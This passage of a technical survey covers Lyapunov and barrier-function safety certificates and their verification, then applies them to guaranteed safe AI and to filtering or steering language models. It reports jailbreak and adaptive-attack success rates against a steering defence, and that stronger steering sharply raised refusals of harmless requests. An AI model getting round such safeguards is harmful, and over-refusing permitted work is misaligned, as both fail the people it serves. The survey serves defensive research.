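So $V$ falls at each step by exactly the cost of that step. If the cost is zero for staying at the target and positive everywhere else, then $V$ is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and falling along every path. $V$ must also be finite, which requires the policy to bring the costs down to zero fast enough. When these conditions hold, a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates long-run cost is already estimating a Lyapunov function.

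Most reinforcement learning algorithms, however, multiply a cost $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Then $V(x)=r+\gamma V(\text{next state})$, and rearranging shows that $V$ falls only where

$$r(x,\pi(x))>(1-\gamma)\,V(x).$$

A discounted value function can increase from every state except the target. Suppose the state grows by 10% a step, $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t$, with cost $x^2$ and discount factor $\gamma=0.8$. The discounted costs add up to $V(x)=x^2/(1-0.8\times1.21)=31.25x^2$, which is finite, zero at the target and positive elsewhere. But the state diverges, and $V$ rises by 21% a step. If the cost on actions is high enough, even the optimal policy under this discount lets the state diverge, because discounting gives little weight to distant costs.

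Berkenkamp and colleagues used discounted costs in their experiment. Their certificate is still valid because the algorithm uses the value function only as a candidate Lyapunov function and checks separately that it decreases. A poor candidate would only make the certified region small.

### The grid check

The algorithm checks the decrease condition at grid points and requires it to hold with a margin at each one, so that it also holds at the states in between.

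Let $\tau$ be the largest 1-norm distance from any state to the nearest grid point. Moving a distance $\tau$ away from a grid point changes $V(x)$ by at most $L_V\tau$. It also changes the action, and therefore the next state. If the dynamics and the policy have Lipschitz constants $L_f$ and $L_\pi$, the next value of $V$ changes by at most $L_VL_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$. The step-to-step change in $V$ therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most

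$$L=L_VL_f(L_\pi+1)+L_V .$$

If $U(x,\pi(x))<V(x)-L\tau$ at every grid point in the region, then $V$ falls at every other state in the region too.

This check must fail very near the target. Since $V$ can't go below zero, it can't fall by more than its current value, which within $\tau$ of the target is at most $L_V\tau$, and so at most $L\tau$. For example, if $x_{t+1}=x_t/2$ and $V=x^2$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$, then $V$ falls by $0.75x^2$ per step, and this change has Lipschitz constant 1.5. With $\tau=0.01$ the required decrease is 0.015, so the check fails wherever $|x|$ is below about 0.14. With a grid a hundred times finer, it still fails wherever $|x|$ is below about 0.014.

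Berkenkamp and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the starting policy already stabilises a small set around the target, so they count its actions there as passing the check. An updated policy that acts differently near the target would need a separate argument, such as an analysis of the linearised system.

The larger problem is the number of grid points. If the cube $[-1,1]^d$ is divided into cells of side $s$, the corners of each cell are $ds/2$ from its centre in the 1-norm. For this distance to equal $\tau$, $s$ must be $2\tau/d$, which gives $d/\tau$ cells along each axis and $(d/\tau)^d$ in all. With $\tau=0.01$, two state variables need 40,000 cells and four need about $2.6\times10^{10}$. A drone usually has twelve state variables (position, orientation and their rates of change), which need about $9\times10^{36}$ cells. A computer checking a billion cells per second would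 finish the four-variable case in under half a minute and the twelve-variable case in nearly $3\times10^{20}$ years.

### Training the certificate

Much recent work represents $V$ or $h$ as a neural network and tries to check it with less computation than a uniform grid requires. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes training the network on samples of the system's behaviour, then using a solver with the full model to prove that the inequalities hold beyond those samples.

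The usual procedure is a loop of training and verification. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) train a controller together with a Lyapunov function and a barrier function, using a loss that is positive wherever a sampled state violates a condition. A verifier then searches the whole domain for violations. If it finds one, they add that state and 20 randomly perturbed copies of it to the training data and train again. The loop succeeds when the verifier proves that no violation remains, but this is not guaranteed, and they cap the loop at 100 rounds.

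The tests used teams of four robots and lines of four vehicles. Each robot or vehicle has its own pair of functions, which depend only on its own state and those of its neighbours. The certificates carry over without another check to a second system whose members have the same dynamics and the same pattern of neighbours. Using separate functions for each member avoids the growth in dimension, but only for systems that break up into repeated parts.

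The verifier is usually the bottleneck. A common choice is an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas or proves that there are none. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the solver with a method that needs less computation. The method divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions and their equivalents in higher ones). Within one simplex, each neuron's output lies between two linear functions of its input. Passing these bounds through the layers gives linear bounds on $h$, and similar steps bound its gradient and the dynamics. Together, these bounds give a linear lower bound on the left-hand side of the barrier condition. A linear function on a simplex is lowest at a corner, so checking this lower bound at the corners is enough.

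If the lower bound is non-negative, the condition holds throughout the simplex. If an upper bound shows a violation, the network is not a valid barrier function. Otherwise the bounds are too loose to decide, and the program cuts the simplex in two and repeats the check on each half. Most cuts occur where $h$ or the barrier condition is close to zero.

The method verified networks with two 64-neuron layers on two systems in 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for the SMT solver dReal. It verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, while dReal timed out. These tests ran on an old consumer graphics card, so current hardware would be faster.

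The systems had only two to four state variables, though. The slowest check, probably of a pole balanced on a cart (the only system with four), took 36 minutes and used just over three million simplices. Its network was no bigger than the one checked in 1.7 seconds. Bound propagation has made larger networks feasible to check, but the number of state variables is still a serious obstacle.

### Checking during operation

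A system visits only a tiny part of its state space, so checking the rest may be wasted work. If checking a single path through a $d$-dimensional cube takes $N$ grid points, checking the whole cube at the same spacing takes about $N^d$. Nobody knows the path in advance, but the system can follow only a limited range of paths over a few seconds.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks a neural barrier function while the system runs. At each step, the monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time, given the limits on its actions. If that region touches the unsafe set, the monitor verifies the part of the barrier's boundary that lies inside the region. If verification fails, a backup controller can take over. The monitor doesn't need information about how the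 main controller works.

The test case was one satellite approaching another, modeled with six state variables. A full check took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. For eight layers of 16 neurons, the check had not finished after two hours. The monitor took under 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when looking 20 seconds ahead, which is well within the 100 milliseconds between the satellite controller's actions.

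The monitor also showed that the network on which the full check had timed out was invalid. In 323 runs from random starting states, it found violations in 5 with a 4-second lookahead and in 164 with a 20-second lookahead. A violation means the certificate fails at a state the system might reach, so the satellite may still have been safe.

The drawback of this approach is that nobody knows before launch whether the certificate will hold. The system needs a backup that works from whatever state it is in when the warning comes, and Henzinger and colleagues concede that near the edge of the safe set the backup may act too late. The prediction also depends on the model, which in this test was a linear approximation of orbital motion.

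### Certificates proposed by language models

Checking a certificate doesn't depend on where it came from, so an unreliable source can propose one without weakening the proof, and a wrong guess only wastes time. Language models suit this role because they tend to propose short formulas, which are easier to check than a large neural network.

*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 systems with one to eight state variables. From a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 produced a valid barrier certificate for 41 of them and ChatGPT-4o for 17. When the researchers also gave the models solved examples of similar systems and the solver's counterexamples to their proposed certificates, the totals rose to 90 and 46. Some of the problems are easy. In one example, the model also designs the controller, which can act on each of the four state variables separately, with no limit on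 the size of its actions.

A newer paper, *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 105 systems, 25 of which have five or more state variables. The model solved 63 at the first attempt and 81 with feedback. It solved 66 of the 80 systems taken from earlier papers, but only 8 of the 14 new high-dimensional ones.

Cao and colleagues also used a stricter standard of proof than usual. Earlier tools often leave out a small ball around the target, where the decrease in $V$ shrinks to zero, or accept an answer correct only up to a numerical tolerance. Cao and colleagues ran five such tools on the systems that each could handle, 51 in all. The tools certified 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of those certificates passed when Cao and colleagues rechecked them against the exact conditions, including all four from Vertovec and colleagues' method. *LLM2Cert* solved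 40 of the 51 under the exact conditions.

To prove the exact conditions, the system sends each one to an SMT solver or to Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. In one example, the language model proposed $h=1-x_1^2-x_2^2$ together with a controller. Solvers quickly proved three of the four conditions. The fourth involved a cosine on an unbounded domain, and the only suitable solver timed out after 30 seconds. The model then wrote a proof in Lean. The first two attempts failed because of a lemma's name and a missing argument, and the third passed.

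The two methods complement each other. Of the 81 successful certificates, SMT solvers alone could prove 59 and Lean alone could prove 64. The solvers proved the certificates for all 41 polynomial systems, usually within seconds, but only 18 of the other 40. Lean proved 34 of those 40, taking more than ten minutes each on average.

These certificates are for systems whose equations are known exactly. None of the proofs covers a large neural network policy or a model learned from data.

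### What "guaranteed" can mean

Papers on safe learning use the word "guarantee" for results of very different strength. Vertovec et al. and Cao et al. prove that their inequalities hold at every state in the domain. These proofs apply to a real machine only to the extent that the model's equations describe it accurately.

Berkenkamp and colleagues' theorem holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ under a statistical model. With $\delta=0.05$, there is at most a 5% chance that the model's error bars miss the true dynamics somewhere. If they miss, the system may fail every time it starts from certain states, so $\delta$ is not the fraction of runs that fail. Otherwise, the system never leaves the certified region. The 5% figure also depends on the assumptions about noise and smoothness used to derive the error bars.

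Most neural controllers have neither kind of proof. Zhou and colleagues note that designers usually just add a penalty for unsafe behaviour to the loss or the reward. A penalty makes violations rarer in states visited during training but gives no guarantee about other states. Henzinger and colleagues tested four networks trained as barrier functions and found that two were invalid.

Zhou and colleagues verify their certificates on a learned model of the dynamics and add a margin for the model's error. But they take that margin from the largest error on a grid of samples, so a larger error between the samples could invalidate the proof.

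## Certificates in guaranteed safe AI and for language models

The certificates described so far cover machines with few state variables. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that powerful AI systems, including general-purpose ones, also need quantitative safety guarantees, because testing can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

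### The three components

The approach has three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* establishes how far the system meets the specification, given the world model. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where feasible it should allow for more outcomes than can actually occur.

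An appendix gives a formal version. Let $S$, $A$ and $O$ be the sets of world states, actions and observations. Write $\Delta(X)$ for the probability distributions over a set $X$, and $\mathcal P(X)$ for its subsets. A policy chooses a distribution over actions from the history of observations and actions. With $\Pi$ the set of policies and $M$ the set of world models, the components are

$$m:S\times A\to\mathcal P(\Delta(O\times S)),\qquad \psi:\Pi\times M\to[0,1],\qquad \mathrm{Ver}:\Pi\times M\to\mathcal P([0,1]).$$

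For each state and action, the world model $m$ gives a set of distributions over what happens next. The specification $\psi$ gives each policy a score, such as its probability of never causing a certain harm. The verifier computes or estimates a range for that score, and the system qualifies if the range is acceptable, for example if it lies entirely above 0.999.

The earlier example of an object near a wall fits this definition. The object's dynamics are the world model. The specification is 1 if the object always stays at or beyond 3 m and 0 otherwise. The verifier checks the barrier inequality and returns 1. If an unknown disturbance acts on the object, the world model gives one outcome for each disturbance in the stated range. The barrier function is the evidence that the verifier checks, not one of the three components.

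Dalrymple and colleagues trace the three-part design of guaranteed safe AI to the General Problem Solver, a program Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961. They don't present their framework as an extension of control theory, although control problems fit the definition. They cite control as a field where writing specifications is routine, giving examples such as proofs that a controller keeps a drone in a safe region.

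The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, makes the link to certificates more explicit. The 2024 thesis for its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed, listed barrier certificates and reach-avoid supermartingales. In the May 2026 version, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann calls Lyapunov functions "the canonical example" of a compact object that proves a property and is far easier to check than to find.

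A *reach-avoid supermartingale* is a non-negative function of the state that is at most 1 at every starting state and at least $1/(1-p)$ at every unsafe state. Until the system reaches its target, the function must also fall on average by at least a fixed amount per step wherever it is below $1/(1-p)$. If such a function exists, a random system reaches the target without first entering the unsafe set with probability at least $p$. For $p=0.99$, the function would have to rise from at most 1 to at least 100 before the system could become unsafe, and a non-negative quantity that never rises on average does that with probability at most 1%.

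### Describing harm

A car's safe set is easy to write down because the state already contains the gap and the speeds. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast this with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the state would have to describe a large part of the world. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would require a less extensive description, but it would also require extracting beliefs from a neural network, which is difficult.

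They do offer a starting definition, in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. Using it requires a causal model, a value for each outcome and a default. Dalrymple and colleagues call supplying these in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge". A rough substitute for harm may not be enough either, because of Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks harm in ordinary situations can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for that measure.

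Critics doubt that the necessary science exists. Biology has nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and even with one, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimates that one biological proposal would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, noting that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to people, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells.

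Their best reply is to specify less. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens doesn't require a theory of disease. Engineers can also specify that a self-driving car must avoid collisions without defining what it means for its camera software to recognise a pedestrian correctly. This approach works for systems with a narrow job but is much less help with a general assistant, because nobody can list its harmful outputs in advance.

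### Keeping the model valid

A world model also has to stay accurate while the system runs. Critics object that the world may be too complex for this, and Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model should include its own uncertainty. For human behaviour, they suggest using a set of possible behaviours instead of a single prediction, with a proof that covers the whole set. This caution limits what the system can do. In the car-following example, allowing for an error of 1 m/s used up nearly all the available braking. An assistant that had to be safe with every conceivable user could hardly answer questions about chemistry.

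They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is only partly convincing, because a proof needs a model that covers everything the policy might lead to, ideally in a form that people can inspect. A planner needs predictions that hold only along the path it chooses, and it can correct them as it goes. Their stronger, more general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

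A simple bound shows how model error accumulates. Suppose the proof covers $n$ steps, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, given that it has been right so far. Then the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the bound is 99% for 100 steps but only about 37% for 10,000. Keeping it at 99% over 10,000 steps would require an $\varepsilon$ of about one in a million. The true probability of staying safe may be much higher, since many model errors do no harm, but the bound doesn't account for this.

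Knowing $\varepsilon$ at all is the harder problem. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, which makes past accuracy a poor guide. A policy chosen for its good predicted outcomes will also tend to lead to situations where the model is too optimistic.

One of their remedies is to approve a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. This makes each proof easier, but a hundred approvals of 100 steps each still cover 10,000 steps, and their bounds multiply to the same 37% unless someone improves the model in between. A short horizon can also miss delayed harm. Safari and Hoagg's driving filter avoids this by making every plan end in a set of states from which a backup controller can keep the car safe forever. The equivalent for a system that gives advice is unclear.

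Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong and hands control to a trusted backup. Switching off a self-driving car's controller would be dangerous, so its backup has to bring the car to a safe state while following a smaller set of core rules that rest on weaker assumptions. The monitor has to detect the error while there is still time to act, and Henzinger and colleagues could not guarantee this for their satellite near the edge of its safe set. A backup controller also can't retract harmful material that the system has already published.

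### Checking the system

No known method can verify a barrier condition across the full state space of a large language model. The neural certificates in the previous section already took a lot of computation to check with six state variables. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read). They want level 8 or above, which requires at least a known limit on how much remains unchecked after a finite time.

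Their framework, though, lets the verifier check each output instead of the network itself, much as a safety filter checks each action regardless of how the controller computed it. For example, an AI system might propose a schedule for a power grid, and a verifier would check that schedule against a model of the grid.

They also expect AI to do much of the proving. They suggest training a system that interacts only with a theorem prover, so that it has little knowledge of the outside world and few ways to affect it. This reply looks stronger now than it did in 2024, since Cao and colleagues' language model could write Lean proofs that the standard solvers couldn't find. But making proofs easier to produce doesn't make the world model more accurate. As Ammann observes, when proof search scales up, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to audit those most carefully.

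### ARIA's change of course

ARIA had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this kind of work, but it cancelled the selection in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without ARIA's help, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win.

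ARIA moved the reserved £18 million to the programme's mathematical and software tools. It also widened the tools' purpose beyond controlling physical systems to include verifying software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control. He wanted results sooner, and feedback comes faster in information technology.

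Ammann also gives a political reason. The original plan was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", but timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

None of these reasons is that the world is too hard to model. Still, the new focus avoids much of that difficulty, because a programming language defines a program's state and dynamics almost completely, leaving mainly the behaviour of the hardware and of attackers to model. Hatfield-Dodds, too, broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

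### Filtering a language model's words

Other researchers apply barrier functions directly to language models, without a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a proof can relate a system's outputs only to its inputs. These methods therefore concern the text a model writes, not the consequences of acting on it. When a language model gives commands to a robot, however, the state is still physical, and an ordinary safety filter can correct the commands before they reach the motors, as the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes.

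*Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the choice of the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, as the action. The dynamics append the token to the text and are known exactly, so all the uncertainty is in the choice of safe set. In the paper's test, the safe set was "positive" text, as judged by RoBERTa, a smaller language model trained to classify sentiment. The barrier function $h$ was RoBERTa's score for "positive" minus the larger of its scores for "neutral" and "negative".

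The filter sets a token's probability to zero unless

$$h(\text{text with the token added})\ge\lambda\,h(\text{text so far}),$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With $\lambda=0$ the score only has to stay non-negative, while with $\lambda=1$ it may never fall. If the score starts non-negative and some token passes at every step, it stays non-negative. Miyaoka and Inoue also prove that the filter makes the smallest possible change to the model's probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They don't prove that a permitted token always exists.

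They ran the filter on Llama 3 8B, prompting it with the first five tokens of each of 50 Reddit posts that the unfiltered model had continued in a non-positive way. GPT-5-mini rated the positivity of the new texts from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.24 without the filter, 0.37 with $\lambda=0$ and 0.66 with $\lambda=1$. The strictest setting rejected about 10,500 tokens per text, compared with a few hundred at the others, and the writing got worse. One continuation of "I agree with you on" satisfied the barrier condition at every step but ended in a string of cheerful hashtags, a small example of Goodhart's law.

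Also, RoBERTa was trained on complete texts, while the filter uses it to evaluate fragments such as "It is a". A sentence may begin as a criticism and end as a compliment, so Miyaoka and Inoue tested a version that evaluates several tokens at a time. *RBCBF*, a method from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, can go back to an earlier point in the text and change the token probabilities from there, whereas a car can't undo its past motion.

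### Steering the model's internal state

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies a control barrier function to a language model's hidden states. The state $z_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$, meaning the list of numbers that one layer computes there. The action $u$ is the change in this list since the previous token. The safe set consists of the hidden states to which a trained classifier $h$ gives a non-negative score. The method, BarrierSteer, works like a robot's safety filter and treats the model's own change in hidden state as the proposed action. At each token that needs correction, it makes the smallest correction that gives $\nabla h(z_t)\cdot u\ge-\alpha h(z_t)$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Several classifiers $h_k$ can share one condition if $h$ is a smooth function that never exceeds the lowest of their scores. The correction has an explicit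 formula, which takes about 2.4 ms to compute per corrected token.

Tran and colleagues' theorem shows that the correction satisfies the barrier condition if, over one step, the hidden state changes exactly as $u$ specifies. But the network computes the next hidden state by processing the whole text again, so the theorem doesn't show that an entire response stays in the safe set, and they don't claim that it does.

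They trained the classifiers on responses to nine types of attack (prompts designed to extract harmful answers) and tested them on harmful requests outside the training set. They also tried an adaptive attack that optimises its prompts against the defended model. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Nine known attacks, undefended | With BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, undefended | With BarrierSteer |
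|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 0.0 | 70 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 0.8 | 74 | 20 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 1.3 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 0.7 | 62 | 25 |

These are large improvements, but the adaptive attack still succeeded about a fifth of the time or more on three of the four models. Steering Qwen2-1.5B more strongly, by raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1, cut the attack's success rate from 25% to 3%. But it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 29% to 77% and lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 56% to 38%. Even at $\alpha = 0.01$, steering roughly halved that model's score on school mathematics problems, though it lowered the other three models' scores only slightly.

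### Keeping a distance from the boundary

A third approach treats the network's layers as moments in time. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep learning from a control vantage point* that each layer adds a change to the numbers it receives, so a deep network resembles a step-by-step numerical solution of a differential equation. In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025) used this idealised model to study a filter that adjusts only the first token's vector, the list of numbers that represents it. The other tokens react to the first through attention. At any given state, for almost every choice of attention weights, the filter can influence the last token's vector, which determines the next word.

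Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, extend that work. The state is the vectors of all the tokens, the action is the adjustment to the first, and the safe set consists of states where a toxicity classifier's score for the last token is at most a threshold. An ordinary barrier function $h$, equal to the threshold minus the score, lets the state come arbitrarily close to the boundary. To keep $h$ above a margin of, say, 0.1, they use a *barrier Lyapunov function*

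$$V=\ln\frac{h}{h-0.1},$$

which grows without limit as $h$ falls towards 0.1. If $V$ stays finite, $h$ can't reach the margin. $V$ can't fall forever, because toxicity scores are never negative and $h$ therefore can't exceed the threshold. So the filter makes $V$ fall only when $h$ is below a chosen level, such as 0.3. They prove that $h$ then never drops below 0.3 or its starting value, whichever is lower.

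The proof requires that the classifier be smooth and that adjustments be continuous and unlimited in size. At the start, $h$ must be above the margin and not falling too fast. The guarantee also fails if the state enters a region where the first token no longer affects the score.

Singh and colleagues simulated a network with two tokens, each a point on a circle. Over 150 runs, the new filter's median closest approach to the toxicity threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary barrier filter. No run crossed the threshold, but 1.3% breached the margin. They suspect that the simulation's discrete time steps caused the breaches, since the theorem assumes continuous time, but they haven't confirmed this. The new filter used 56 times as much control effort as the ordinary one. Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models.

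### When the classifier is wrong

All three proofs concern a classifier's score. If the classifier gives a harmful text a safe score, the filter can let that text through without contradicting the theorem. The car whose radar always read 2 m too long had the same problem.

A margin can compensate for this kind of error if someone can bound the error. Singh and colleagues show how when a smooth substitute replaces a classifier that isn't smooth. If the two scores never differ by more than $\eta$, enforcing a margin larger than $\eta$ on the substitute also keeps the original score below its threshold. The same argument would cover the difference between a classifier's score and actual harm, but nobody has a bound on that difference. An engineer can check a radar against a measured distance, but developers can check a harm score only against human or automated judgements of sample texts, and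 an attacker will look for texts unlike the samples.
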